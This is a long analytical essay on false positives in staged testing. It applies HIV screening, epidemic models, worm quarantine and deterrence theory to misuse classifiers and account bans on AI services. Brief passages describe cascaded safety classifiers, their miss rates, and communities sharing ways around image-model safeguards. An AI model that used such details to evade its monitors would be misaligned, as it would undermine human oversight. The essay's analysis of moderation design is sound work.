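| Flagged | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| Banned after review | 855 | 500 | 63% |

The service now wrongly bans 500 people instead of 9,999, but it has to carry out 10,899 reviews and misses another 45 misusers. The break-even ratio of *b* to *c* falls from 11 to about 0.6, not counting the cost of the reviews. If *b* is 20 times *c*, the net benefit is 16,600 units, compared with 8,001 for banning everyone flagged and 11,000 for the stricter threshold without review. The 45 missed misusers would outweigh the 9,499 wrongful bans avoided only if *b* were more than about 211 times *c*.

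The 5% is the reviewers' error rate on innocent users whom the classifier has already flagged. A service that tested its reviewers on randomly chosen innocent users would get a lower figure, because flagged conversations tend to look suspicious to people too. If reviewers uphold 25% of wrong flags, the service bans 2,500 innocent users and the PPV is about 25%. In general, the combined false-positive rate is *FPR*₁ · *FPR*₂ plus the covariance of the two tests' errors among innocent people. This covariance is positive when both tests tend to go wrong on the same people.

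So it matters that the second test is of a different kind. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* warns that repeating a test under the same conditions, perhaps with the same person interpreting it, may not give an independent result. An AI reviewer trained on the same examples as the classifier, or a person who sees the classifier's score before reading the conversation, may repeat the classifier's mistake. A reviewer who looks at the rest of the account, or asks the user what the work is for, is more likely to notice it.

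A second test may reduce false positives without changing which group bears most of them. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) describes a system for finding hijacked business accounts in which a second stage cut false positives from 138 to 41. Legitimate businesses that had changed their content, language or target market made up nearly four-fifths of the false positives both before and after the second stage.

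The first test can be fairly crude if a flag leads only to a closer look. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a design in which a small model screens all traffic to Claude and passes about 10% of it to a model that costs three times as much to run. This costs a little under half as much as running the larger model on everything. But each stage misses some real cases. OpenAI's first screen for its agent caught 96% of biology-related material, and its second caught 84% of the dangerous material in a deliberately hard test. If both rates applied to the same conversations and the errors were independent, together they would catch about 80%.

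### One false positive among 135,187 recruits

Staged testing can be precise even when the base rate is as low as in the running example. In the 1980s the US military gave everyone who applied to join an HIV test, and about 1.4 in 1,000 were positive, according to the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC). *Measurement of the false positive rate in a screening program* (Burke and colleagues, 1988) examined 17- and 18-year-olds from rural counties in states with few AIDS cases, a group in which false positives should have been most prominent.

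Of 135,187 such applicants, 15 had received a positive diagnosis. Burke and colleagues retested stored blood from those 15 with four methods. Fourteen samples were positive on all four and one was negative. The base rate was therefore about 1 in 9,700 and the PPV was 93%. With only 15 positives, the PPV is uncertain, and a 95% confidence interval extends down to about 68%. Burke and colleagues did not retest the applicants who had tested negative, so the number of missed infections is unknown.

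The series formula explains how this was possible. CDC's *Serologic Testing for Antibody to Human Immunodeficiency Virus* (1988) gives a specificity of about 99.8% for the standard screening test, as used on donated blood. At that rate, the test alone would have produced about 270 false positives among the recruits, compared with 14 real infections. The second test, a Western blot, detects antibodies to particular proteins of the virus and had an estimated specificity of 99.4% in the Army's laboratories. If the two tests' errors were independent, the second test would have left 0.6% of the 270, or between one and two false positives, and Burke and colleagues found one.

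Repeating the first test would not have been enough, because repetition removes random laboratory errors but not those caused by lasting characteristics of the patient. In *HIV infection in Xi’an, China*, a screening test with a specificity of 99.94% was repeatedly positive for 217 of 154,005 people, and 100 of the 217 did not have HIV. Older people, pregnant women and cancer patients were more likely to get these false positives.

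Burke and colleagues credited several features of the programme besides its sequence of tests. Laboratories interpreted Western blots conservatively, and nobody received a final diagnosis until a second, newly drawn blood sample also tested positive. The programme also had strict quality control, which was necessary because 10 of the 19 laboratories that bid for the military's Western blot work failed a proficiency test at least once.

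An AI service could copy much of this by requiring clear evidence before upholding a flag and mixing cases with known answers into its reviewers' queue. Its closest equivalent to a new blood sample is evidence from outside the flagged conversation, which could show that a thief or a family member was using the account. But it has nothing like the four laboratory methods that gave the same result for 14 of the 15 recruits. Reviewers have to infer a user's intentions from text, and two careful reviewers may disagree about the same conversation.

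### When reviewers run out of time

At ten minutes each, the 10,899 reviews in the running example take about 1,800 hours, or a month's work for a dozen people. Suppose the service has only those dozen reviewers and lowers the threshold to catch more misusers. Sensitivity rises from 90% to 95%, but the false-positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, so the service now makes 950 correct flags and 49,995 wrong ones in a month.

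The reviewers can spend ten minutes on each case and leave most of the queue unreviewed, or rush through all of it at about two minutes per case. The next table is based on the assumption that rushed reviewers uphold 70% of correct flags and 15% of wrong ones.

| Threshold and review | Flags | Misusers banned | Innocent users banned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original, all reviewed | 10,899 | 855 | 500 |
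| Lower, cases taken at random | 50,945 | 193 | 535 |
| Lower, all reviewed in a rush | 50,945 | 665 | 7,499 |
| Lower, highest scores first | 50,945 | 855 | 500 |

A more sensitive classifier can therefore lead to fewer bans of real misusers. If reviewers take cases at random or in order of arrival, most of the misusers are still in the queue at the end of the month. The queue also grows by 40,000 cases a month, which is nearly four months' work. Leaving flagged accounts open in the meantime lets the misuse continue, while suspending them leaves tens of thousands of innocent people waiting for a review.

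Reviewing the highest scores first avoids the loss, but then lowering the threshold achieves nothing, because reviewers reach their capacity before they get to the extra cases. Lim and colleagues measured their system under this kind of limit, by counting how many suspicious accounts investigators would find if they could check only a fixed number. On one synthetic dataset with 1,643 suspicious accounts, the 500 highest-ranked alerts included about 460 of them, and the next 500 included only about 170 more.

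More staff, a better classifier or an automated second stage would let the service benefit from the lower threshold. An automated stage that upheld 95% of correct flags and 10% of wrong ones would reduce the 50,945 cases to about 5,900, which the same dozen people could review with time to spare. OpenAI similarly reserves in-depth investigations for a limited subset of cases.

### Appeals as a test that only some people take

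An appeal is another test in series, but only people who apply take it. It can correct a wrongful ban but can't find a misuser the classifier missed.

Suppose that, of the 855 misusers and 500 innocent users banned after review, a fifth of the misusers and half of the innocent users appeal. The service reinstates 5% of the misusers who appeal and 80% of the innocent users who do.

| | Misusing | Innocent |
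|---|---:|---:|
| Banned after review | 855 | 500 |
| Appealed | 171 | 250 |
| Reinstated | 9 | 200 |
| Still banned | 846 | 300 |

Appeals raise the share of bans that are correct from 63% to 74% and require only 421 more reviews. Most of the 300 people still wrongly banned never appealed. If only a tenth of the innocent users had appealed, the service could have reinstated at most 50 of them, however good its appeal reviewers were.

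The number of successful appeals is therefore a poor measure of how often a service is wrong. In this example, the service reverses 209 of its 1,355 bans, or 15%, although 37% of the bans were mistaken. It reverses 50% of the bans that users appealed, which overstates the error rate because innocent users were more likely to appeal. To estimate the error rate, the service would have to re-examine a random sample of all its bans, including those nobody appealed.

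Appeals can catch errors that earlier reviews missed, because the user can supply new facts, such as a university job or a contract to test a company's security. Appeals lose that advantage if users don't know what they are accused of, or if the same reviewer reads the same conversation again.

Practical obstacles limit who appeals and how much an appeal helps. Anthropic requires users to log in to the banned account to reach its appeal form, and has warned that replies are taking longer than normal. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* acknowledges that the company's safeguards may flag legitimate security research, and tells customers to contact support if they need access back before a seven-day limit ends. An appeal that takes longer than that will not restore their access any sooner. When OpenAI blocks one of a business's end users for a high-confidence violation, it currently has no way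 to unblock that person's identifier, so a reviewer who found that the block was a mistake could not reverse it.

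## An epidemic model in which a test lowers transmission while mislabelling healthy people

In an epidemic, a test's false positives can help slow transmission as well as causing harm. A healthy person who gets a false positive and stays at home is less likely to catch the disease, and so less likely to pass it on.

Villela (2015) built a mathematical model in which testing can end an epidemic but also labels healthy people as infected. According to a calculation from the model's published parameters, mislabelling healthy people contributes more to controlling the epidemic than finding infected people does.

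### Villela's model

Epidemic models of this kind divide a population into groups and set the rates at which people move between them. Villela's model splits people who don't have the disease into the susceptible and those who are "susceptible but deemed infected" after a false positive. Infected people are either undetected or "infected and tested positive".

Suppose that testing takes place at a rate *r*. Healthy people move into the "deemed infected" group at the rate

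θ = *r*(1 − *Sp*)

and infected people move into the "tested positive" group at the rate

α = *r* · *Se*

where *Sp* and *Se* are the test's specificity and sensitivity, as before. A healthy person who is deemed infected catches the disease at a lower rate, as one would expect of somebody who has less contact with others. An infected person who tests positive recovers sooner, as one would expect with treatment, but until then infects others at the same rate as an undetected person. The model never releases people who are wrongly deemed infected. Villela left their release to future work.

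| Quantity | Symbol | Value per unit of time |
|---|:---:|---:|
| Infection rate, susceptible people | β | 0.15 |
| Infection rate, people wrongly deemed infected | β′ | 0.10 |
| Recovery rate, undetected infected people | γ | 0.10 |
| Recovery rate, infected people who tested positive | γ′ | 0.15 |
| Rate at which people enter and leave the population | μ | 0.003 |

The result of interest is the reproduction number, *R*₀, which is the average number of people one infected person infects in an otherwise uninfected population. An outbreak dies out if it is below 1. In Villela's model it is the product of two quantities:

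*R*₀ = [(μβ + θβ′) / (μ + θ)] · [(α + γ′ + μ) / ((α + γ + μ)(γ′ + μ))]

Testing brings the epidemic under control if the product of two quantities is less than one. The first is the average rate at which one infected person infects healthy people, which falls from β towards β′ as the test mislabels more healthy people. The second is the average time a person stays infectious, which falls as the test finds more infected people.

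Without testing, the infection rate is 0.15 and an infection lasts 9.7 units of time on average, so *R*₀ is 1.456 and the disease spreads. Villela's example test has a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.67. At a testing rate of 0.08, the infection rate falls to 0.105 and the duration to 8.3, which makes *R*₀ about 0.88.

The later journal version, *Imperfect testing of individuals for infectious diseases*, also derives the critical testing rate at which *R*₀ reaches 1. With the values above, that rate is about 0.031.

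Villela also calculates a relative cost of testing. Both this ratio and the number of mislabelled people rise with the testing rate. In a population without the disease, the share of people who end up deemed infected is θ/(μ + θ), which is 77% at the critical rate and 90% at a rate of 0.08. The share is so high because people stay in the population for an average of 333 units of time, while at the 0.08 rate the test wrongly labels a healthy person after an average of 38.

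### What the false positives contribute

Changing only the test in the model separates the two effects. The next table gives the results for a testing rate of 0.08. Like the other figures in this section that use assumptions different from Villela's, they are new calculations from the published parameters.

| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | *R*₀ | Healthy people deemed infected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
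| None | – | – | 1.46 | 0% |
| Villela's example | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 90% |
| No false positives | 0.98 | 1 | 1.25 | 0% |
| Finds no infected people | 0 | 0.67 | 1.02 | 90% |
| Labels a random third of people | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 90% |
| Labels everyone | 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 96% |

Finding infected people reduces *R*₀ by only 14%, from 1.46 to 1.25, and the disease still spreads. Mislabelling healthy people reduces it by 30%, to 1.02, even if the test detects no infections. In Villela's example, *R*₀ falls below 1 only when both effects are combined.

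The last two rows describe tests that ignore the samples. Calling a random third of people infected would end the epidemic, and calling everybody infected would do slightly better than Villela's test. The model shows that an imperfect test can control an epidemic, but the example resembles a lockdown imposed on one person at a time.

A test without false positives could also bring *R*₀ below 1, but only at a testing rate of about 2.4, nearly 80 times the critical rate for Villela's example. Even with unlimited testing, *R*₀ would fall no lower than 0.98.

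These results depend heavily on nobody ever being released. If healthy people left the "deemed infected" group after one unit of time on average, only about 3% of healthy people would be in it at any time, and *R*₀ would be 1.24, almost the same as with no false positives. To keep *R*₀ below 1, the health authorities would have to hold them for about 69 units of time, seven times as long as an untreated infection lasts.

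The false positives in Villela's example look valuable partly because a positive test does so little to stop infected people from spreading the disease. A positive result cuts a healthy person's risk of infection by a third but does not make an infected person any less infectious while the illness lasts. If infected people also passed on the disease a third less after a positive test, a test with no false positives would give an *R*₀ of 1.11. If they infected nobody, as in strict isolation, *R*₀ would be 0.83, and the epidemic would end without restricting any healthy people.

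Bugalia and Tripathi (2022), in *Assessing potential insights of an imperfect testing strategy*, build on Villela's work but leave out false positives because they don't increase *R*₀. Their cost ratio counts only infected people, so mislabelling most of the population as infected would not raise it.

### Tuberculosis figures that appear to be swapped

Villela took the example's sensitivity and specificity from *Meta-analysis to compare the accuracy of GeneXpert, MODS and the WHO 2007* (Walusimbi, Bwanga and colleagues, 2013), which pooled 15 studies of GeneXpert, a rapid genetic test for tuberculosis. The paper focused on patients whose tuberculosis doesn't show up in their sputum under a microscope.

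Walusimbi and colleagues report a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 98%, the reverse of Villela's values. Their raw counts match those percentages, since the test detected 324 of 481 people with tuberculosis and correctly cleared 1,534 of 1,565 people without it. Bugalia and Tripathi cite the figures in the same order as Walusimbi and colleagues. Villela therefore appears to have swapped them.

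The swap changes the result of the example. With a sensitivity of 0.67 and a specificity of 0.98, *R*₀ at the same testing rate is about 1.14, so the epidemic continues. About 35% of healthy people still end up deemed infected, because even at a small error rate, errors accumulate over the hundreds of units of time in the model.

A higher sensitivity would not bring *R*₀ below 1. The test is probably more sensitive in tuberculosis patients in general, since Walusimbi and colleagues looked only at cases that are hard to diagnose. But if sensitivity and specificity were both 0.98, *R*₀ would still be 1.11. In the studies where at least 30% of patients had HIV, the sensitivity was only 54% and the specificity 99%, which gives an *R*₀ of 1.22.

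The model's mathematics is unaffected, and enough testing can still end the epidemic. With the values in the right order, the critical testing rate is about 0.164, five times as high as before. At that rate, about half of healthy people end up wrongly labelled as infected.

### Whether isolating healthy people slows the disease

Villela's model assumes that infected people have fewer chances to infect anyone when healthy people isolate. This is plausible on a bus, where an infected passenger would have fewer people within reach of a cough, but less plausible when an infected person wants company and visits another friend because the first is isolating.

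*Epidemic Management via Imperfect Testing* (Palma, Caprioli and Mari, 2023) makes the second assumption, that people keep up the same number of contacts and so those who remain in circulation meet each other more often. The false-positive rate then drops out of the formula for the reproduction number at the start of an outbreak. There are fewer healthy people to infect, but each of them meets infected people more often, and the two effects cancel. If contacts in Villela's example worked like this, *R*₀ would be 1.25 however many healthy people the test mislabelled.

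Palma and colleagues simulated an epidemic in which one infected person would initially infect three others. The test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, and healthy people took it once every 60 days on average. People who weren't infected accounted for about 64% of all the time spent in isolation. Infections rose when healthy people were tested more often, partly because nobody in the model is tested again after leaving isolation. A healthy person could get a false positive, leave isolation, catch the disease and then spread it unchecked. The policies that best limited both infections and time in isolation were to test people with symptoms almost daily and hardly test anyone else.

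False positives can reduce disease in a model where people replace their lost contacts. In *The threat of asymptomatic carriers and the benefits of testing*, Zamboni (2025) studied a disease that has become permanently established. When many people are infected, isolating healthy people makes infected people meet each other more often, and those contacts cause no new infections. In one example, the test detected 80% of carriers without symptoms and wrongly isolated 20% of healthy people. Eliminating the false positives increased the share of the population that was ill.

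Zamboni also asked whether the benefit outweighed the harm to the people in isolation, and found that this depended on the disease. More false positives left the population worse off when the disease had a transmission rate of 0.7 and a health cost of 2, but better off when those figures were 0.8 and 3. False positives can help because people in the model consider only their own risk of falling ill, not the risk they pose to others, so they go out more than is best for everyone. A false positive corrects this by keeping some of them at home.

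This benefit is real, but it comes from reducing contacts, which doesn't require a bad test. A government could ask everyone to go out a little less, which would spread the burden without telling healthy people that they were infected. A test's advantage is that it can spare most people such restrictions, and every false positive reduces that advantage. Chladná, Kopfová and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of diagnostic testing on the isolation rate in a compartmental model*, found that mass testing could control the coronavirus with a much lower rate of isolation than quarantining people indiscriminately.

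Isolating healthy people can help control an epidemic even when the test never mislabels them. The model in *Testing and Isolation Efficacy* (Gharouni, Abdelmalek and colleagues, 2022) has no false positives, but people may isolate while they wait for their results. If they isolate about as carefully as people with confirmed infections, faster results can increase the reproduction number, because healthy people resume contact with others sooner.

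### When a wrong result sends people out

In April 2020 the British health secretary, Matt Hancock, said that no test was better than a bad test. *Is "no test is better than a bad test"?* (Gray, Calleja and colleagues, 2020) examined that claim by modelling a country of 67 million people, about the size of the United Kingdom. It compared two kinds of test for the coronavirus. A viral test shows whether someone is infected now, and people who test positive go into quarantine. An antibody test shows whether someone has had the disease, and under a proposed "immunity passport" scheme, people who test positive would be allowed out of lockdown.

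False positives on the viral test took healthy people out of circulation, as in Villela's model, but so few that the effect on the epidemic was negligible. In the scenario where lockdown ended at once, the country could carry out at most 200,000 viral tests a day, with a specificity of 90%. Even if everyone tested had been healthy, false positives would have put 20,000 people a day into quarantine, or 0.03% of the population.

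False positives on the antibody test were dangerous because they released people who wrongly believed they were immune. If nearly all of 200,000 people tested each day had never had the disease, a test with 50% specificity would release about 100,000 of them daily, and one with 98% specificity about 4,000. Gray and colleagues found that specificities below 90% led to extreme second peaks of infection. The test's sensitivity had no discernible effect on the number of infections, though a more sensitive test released immune people sooner.

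Even when the two tests have the same error rate and mislabel the same number of people, errors from one slightly slow the epidemic and errors from the other restart it. The error rate alone therefore can't show whether mistakes will add to the harm or reduce it, because that depends on the action a result triggers. A ban from an AI service is different from the actions that either test triggers.

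Likewise, a false negative on a viral test does no extra harm if the infected person would have gone out anyway, but it does harm if they would otherwise have stayed at home. *An imperfect test for a virus can be worse than no test* (Whitmeyer, 2021) gives an example in which a free and moderately informative test leaves society worse off than no test. In the same example, offering the test only to people who would not have isolated without it always makes society better off.

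### Healthy students in isolation rooms

People who receive false positives need looking after, even when those false positives do nothing to spread the disease. *Assessment of SARS-CoV-2 Screening Strategies to Permit the Safe Reopening of College* (Paltiel, Zheng and Walensky, 2020) models an 80-day semester at a college with 5,000 students, 10 of whom arrive with undetected coronavirus infections. Another 10 students a week catch it from outside, and each infected student would infect 2.5 others. Anyone who tests positive moves to an isolation dormitory within eight hours. A second, perfectly specific test then identifies the healthy students, who go back after a day, while infected students stay for two weeks on average.

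The screening test in the next table has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 98%.

| Screening | Infections over the semester | Students in isolation on an average day | Of whom infected | Of whom healthy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Daily | 162 | 116 | 21 | 95 |
| Every two days | 243 | 76 | 28 | 48 |
| Weekly | 1,840 | 121 | 108 | 13 |

If the college waited for symptoms instead of screening, 4,970 students would catch the disease. Screening prevents a great deal of harm, even though four out of five students isolated under the daily programme are healthy. The disease spreads so fast that each infection caught early prevents many others, while a false positive keeps a healthy student in isolation for one day.

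That day still counts when the college decides how often to test. Testing daily instead of every two days prevents 81 more infections but puts another 47 healthy students in isolation on an average day. Over the semester, that is about 46 days of needless isolation for each extra infection prevented. Paltiel and colleagues put the financial cost at $28,400 per infection prevented, well above the $8,500 they thought society should be willing to pay, so they preferred testing every two days. They did not count the effects of false positives on students' quality of life. Including those effects would have strengthened the case against daily testing.

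If errors were independent, four out of five students who stayed healthy would get at least one false positive across 80 daily tests. Paltiel and colleagues warned that so many false alarms could cause panic and undermine confidence in the programme.

They concluded that the test's specificity would matter far more than its sensitivity. Raising the specificity from 98% to 99.7% would cut the average number of healthy students in isolation from 95 to 15. Raising the sensitivity from 70% to 90% would prevent only 13 of the 162 infections under daily screening, because an infected student missed one day will probably test positive in the next day or two.

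The second test matters as much as either number. If the college screened students daily and isolated everyone who tested positive for two full weeks, with no way to recognise false positives, roughly 1,000 healthy students would be in isolation at any time, about a fifth of the college.

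## Whether the epidemic result carries over to account bans

A wrongful ban can do good the way a false positive does in an epidemic only if innocent users pick up misuse from other users and losing their accounts prevents this.

### Matching the terms

Each part of the model in *Imperfect testing of individuals for infectious diseases* has a rough counterpart on an AI service.

| In the epidemic model | On an AI service | Where the match is poor |
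|---|---|---|
| Susceptible person | User who is not misusing the service | Most users would never misuse it, whomever they met |
| Infected person | Misuser | Many misusers start on their own |
| Transmission | One user draws another into misuse | Users of a private chatbot do not meet there |
| Treatment or isolation after a positive test | Suspension or ban after a flag | A banned user may open another account |
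| Recovery | The misuser gives up | Recovery brings immunity in the model, but a former misuser can start again |
| Healthy person deemed infected | Innocent user with a ban | The ban removes the service but not the user's contact with misusers elsewhere |

In Villela's model, testing speeds up recovery for infected people and lowers the risk of infection for healthy people mislabelled as infected. A ban should affect a misuser more strongly than a positive test affects an infected person, because it immediately stops everything the misuser was doing with that account.

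The second channel, protecting the isolated person from exposure, is much weaker for account bans. Staying at home keeps a person away from infectious people, but a banned user can still read a forum that explains how to get round a model's safeguards and try the advice on a rival service.

### Bans when misuse does not spread

Suppose first that people turn to misuse independently of one another. Each month *a* new misusers arrive. Active misusers give up of their own accord at a monthly rate *g*, and the service detects and bans them at a rate *d*. A share *q* of the banned misusers return at once with new accounts. (This *q* is not the probability used for the treatment threshold.) The number of active misusers, *M*, settles where arrivals equal departures:

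*a* = *gM* + *d*(1 − *q*)*M*

*M* = *a* / (*g* + *d*(1 − *q*))

If 100 new misusers arrive each month and *g* is 0.1, a service that bans nobody has 1,000 active misusers, as in the running example. The next table shows results for a service with a detection rate of 0.5.

| Share of banned misusers who return | Active misusers | Reduction due to bans |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 167 | 83% |
| 50% | 286 | 71% |
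| 80% | 500 | 50% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0% |

If 80% of banned misusers return, doubling the detection rate would lower the number of misusers from 500 to 333, while halving the share who return would lower it to 250. Such a service would do better to work on recognising returning misusers than on catching more of them the first time.

A more sensitive classifier raises *d* and so affects the result, but specificity does not appear in the formula. The number of active misusers would be the same whether the service banned ten innocent users or a million, so false positives do harm here with no benefit to offset it.

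### How likely an innocent user is to turn to misuse

That model treats every misuser as a newcomer. If some existing users turn to misuse later, banning them while they are still innocent could prevent it. Write *h* for the probability that an innocent user would have turned to misuse during the ban. The ban then averts harm of at most *hb* on average, which exceeds the harm it does only if

*h* > *c*/*b*

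If *b* is 20 times *c*, the user would need at least a 5% chance of becoming a misuser.

The actual chance is probably far smaller. Suppose all 100 new misusers each month come from the 9,999,000 innocent users in the running example. An innocent user's risk is then about 1 in 100,000 a month, or 0.12% over a ten-year ban, and *b* would have to be more than 800 times *c*. By contrast, a disease with a reproduction number of 1.46, as Villela assumed, would infect about 55% of a closed population, by the standard formula for the size of an outbreak. Protecting a randomly chosen healthy person from that disease has some value, even if it means keeping them at home for a while.

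Wrongly flagged users may be more likely than others to turn to misuse. Someone who asks a chatbot how stalkers track phones might be a worried victim, but might also be tempted to track somebody. If wrongly flagged users are no more likely than anyone else to turn to misuse, any argument for banning them to prevent future misuse applies equally to every user.

### Where misuse spreads from user to user

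Cheating in online games is a good case for measuring this kind of contagion, because game companies record who played with whom and whom they later banned. *Cheaters in the Steam Community Gaming Social Network* (2011) covers more than 12 million players, over 700,000 of whom had profiles publicly marked for cheating. Fair players with more cheaters as friends were more likely to become cheaters. But people may choose friends who resemble them, which would produce the same correlation without any contagion.

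Kim and Tsvetkova (2020), in *Cheating in online gaming spreads through observation and victimization*, reduced this problem by studying strangers. They used records of 1.1 million matches played on one South Korean server in March 2019 in PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds, a shooting game that assigns opponents at random. They counted how often players started cheating within a week of seeing someone cheat or being killed by a cheater. Then they reshuffled the players within each match 1,000 times, keeping teams together, to see how often the same sequence would occur by chance.

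Neither seeing cheaters nor being killed by them made a detectable difference by itself, but cheating appeared to spread to players who had repeatedly experienced both. Even so, few players began cheating this way. About 1.19 million people shared at least one match with a cheater, and the company banned 6,161 players that month. If every banned player had learned to cheat from another cheater, that would be only 0.5% of the people exposed, although the company probably missed many cheaters. Kim and Tsvetkova also had to estimate when each banned player began cheating. They could not do this from the playing records for about half of the banned players, so they assumed those players began two days before the ban.

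A person who uses a private chatbot rarely sees another user's misuse, let alone suffers from it repeatedly. The chatbot Grok is an exception, because people can use it publicly on the social network X, where other users can read a request, see the result and copy the wording. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined about 50,000 public conversations in which Grok had generated an image. Roughly 3% produced a sexualised image of a real person without that person's consent. The study shows that users had the opportunity to imitate such requests, but it did not test whether people who saw them were more likely to make their own.

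Misuse also spreads through communities outside the service. Within months of the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, people had formed groups to make sexual images of others without their consent, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025). Members shared versions of the model adapted for explicit content and ways to get around the safety measures. Stable Diffusion runs on a person's own computer, so there was no account to ban. Even with a hosted model, banning an innocent user would not keep that person out of such a group.

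Hijacked accounts come closest to a real infection. A thief who takes over one account may use it to send messages that trick other people into giving up their passwords. An innocent user with a weak password is then susceptible in almost the medical sense. Closing that user's account would keep the thief out, but so would requiring a new password, which does far less harm. Likewise, if a fraud network recruits ordinary people to open accounts for it, a warning may be enough to deter them.

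### What contagion changes

The simple model can include contagion. Suppose each active misuser draws *k* innocent users into misuse every month. As long as misusers are a tiny share of all users,

*M* = *a* / (*g* + *d*(1 − *q*) − *k*)

if the bottom of the fraction is positive. The reproduction number is *k* / (*g* + *d*(1 − *q*)), and misuse keeps growing if it is above 1.

Suppose *k* is 0.05, so that a misuser who is never banned draws in 0.5 other people on average over their career. Without bans, there would be 2,000 active misusers. With a detection rate of 0.5 and 80% of banned misusers returning, there would be 667. Bans would reduce misuse by 67%, compared with 50% when misuse doesn't spread, because each correct ban also prevents misuse that the banned person would have passed on.

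Wrongful bans barely reduce the number of active misusers. If 0.1% of innocent users (ten thousand people) are banned at any given time, and the ban protects them completely, *k* falls by 0.1% and the number of active misusers falls from 666.7 to 666.4.

False positives could matter if misuse spread very fast. At a *k* of 0.3, the reproduction number would be 1.5 despite the bans. Lowering it to 1 through wrongful bans alone would require banning a third of innocent users. Villela's example also involved false positives on a large scale, with 90% of healthy people mislabeled.

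The published model closest to Villela's deals with computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one machine to another. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2003), in *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense*, analysed a defence that blocks a computer's suspicious traffic at the first sign of infection and lifts the block automatically after a short time. Healthy computers in quarantine can't catch the worm, so false alarms do slow it down. If *p*₁ is the share of infected computers in quarantine and *p*₂ the share of healthy ones, the infection rate is multiplied by

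(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

In the simulation, the detector takes five seconds on average to flag an infected computer, and it wrongly flags each healthy one about twice a day. Each quarantine lasts ten seconds, so at any moment about 67% of the infected computers are in quarantine, but only 0.02% of the healthy ones. Correct quarantines cut the infection rate by two-thirds, and false alarms cut it by a further 0.02%.

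Longer quarantines would make false alarms more harmful. If each one lasted a day, two-thirds of the healthy computers would be in quarantine at any time, and the defence might do more damage than the worm. Zou and colleagues argue for short quarantines. Because a ten-second mistake does little harm, defenders can use a more sensitive detector that catches infected machines earlier. They also suggest blocking only the suspicious kind of traffic. An AI service could copy both ideas by briefly withholding one feature from a suspicious account instead of banning it.

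Models of abusive behaviour between people tend to leave out false positives. Blanco, Briceno and colleagues (2014), in *The Dynamics of Offensive Messages in the World of Social Media*, modelled offensive tweets as a contagion that Twitter could control by quarantining offenders. They estimated from a small sample of anti-gay tweets that about 99.9% of users who saw such a message would not repeat it. Because the contagion is so weak, quarantining 1% to 2% of offenders at each step is enough in their model to guarantee that the number of offenders falls. The model never quarantines innocent users, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of doing so by mistake.

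*Evaluating Moderation in Online Social Network* (Milli, Pollacci and Guidotti, 2025) simulated toxic behaviour spreading through an artificial network. A moderator sends warnings to toxic users, who may then stop. Warnings tailored to a user's personality and sent after several toxic messages worked better than sending everyone the same warning. This result followed partly from the assumptions that users respond differently to warnings and that the moderator has correct information about their personalities. The simulation also has no false positives, because only toxic users can post toxic messages.

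### Deterrence when the service makes mistakes

Bans can also prevent misuse by making people afraid to try it. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, set out the standard economic model of deterrence with mistakes. A person compares the expected result of breaking a rule with that of obeying it. Suppose misuse would bring a user a gain *G*, a ban would cost the user *F*, and the service bans everyone it flags. A misuser loses *F* with probability *Se*, and an innocent user loses it with probability 1 − *Sp*. Misuse therefore pays only if

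*G* > *F* · (*Se* − (1 − *Sp*))

The expression in brackets is the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, which is how much misuse raises a user's chance of being banned. Missing misusers and banning innocent users both shrink that difference, so both errors weaken deterrence. The economist Ivan Png worked this out in 1986. In the basic model, a one-percentage-point increase in either error has the same effect.

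For an ordinary user in the running example, the expression in brackets is 0.899. If losing the account would cost that person $100, misuse adds $89.90 to the expected loss, only ten cents less than it would without false positives. The threat is much weaker for the specialist described earlier, who has an 88% chance of collecting three wrong flags over 100 innocent conversations. If the service bans people after three flags and misuse would raise the specialist's chance of a ban to 99%, misuse adds only $11 to the expected loss. If the classifier would flag a user whatever they did, the threat of a ban gives that user no reason to avoid misuse.

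Polinsky and Shavell argue that wrongful punishment also discourages people from taking part in a useful activity at all. A security researcher who expects to be banned may avoid the service, even if the ban never comes.

Wrongful bans may weaken deterrence more than missed misusers do. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) shows that this holds for people who dislike risk. Losing a given amount hurts more when a person has less, and an innocent person has no proceeds from an offence to offset the loss. Such people therefore give more weight to the risk of an undeserved penalty than to the chance of escaping a deserved one.

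Rizzolli and Stanca also review Isaac Ehrlich's 1982 objection that punishing an innocent person can strengthen deterrence if would-be offenders believe the person was guilty. A company's published ban total could deter misuse in the same way, since readers can't tell which bans were mistakes. But the effect depends on the mistakes staying hidden, and a wrongly banned user can tell friends what happened.

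Henrik Lando objected in 2006 that convicting the wrong person for a crime needn't affect deterrence. A man can be wrongly convicted of another man's robbery whether or not he commits one himself, so the risk gives him no reason to rob. The nearest case on an AI service is a ban for something a thief did with a stolen account, but wrong flags more often come from the user's own harmless conversations. A ban also can't be imposed twice on the same account, so someone who expects to lose it anyway has less reason to avoid misusing it.

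Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, ask which rule would minimise crime if people respond to incentives in this way. The best rule maximises sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, which is the Youden index. This rule doesn't depend on the base rate, because a person can't change how common crime is in their group. Using a stricter threshold for a high-crime group would punish more of its innocent members and weaken their reason to obey the law. This is an argument against treating users from one country more harshly because misuse is common there. It is a weaker argument against stricter screening of users who have already broken the rules, because they could have avoided doing so.

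But Jung and colleagues' rule counts only crime, not the harm of punishing innocent people, so maximising deterrence is a poor goal when nearly everyone being screened is innocent. Suppose a service could raise its sensitivity to 95% by accepting a false-positive rate of 5%. The gap between the two rates would grow from 89.9 to 90 percentage points, which would improve deterrence very slightly, but the service would ban about 500,000 innocent users instead of 10,000.

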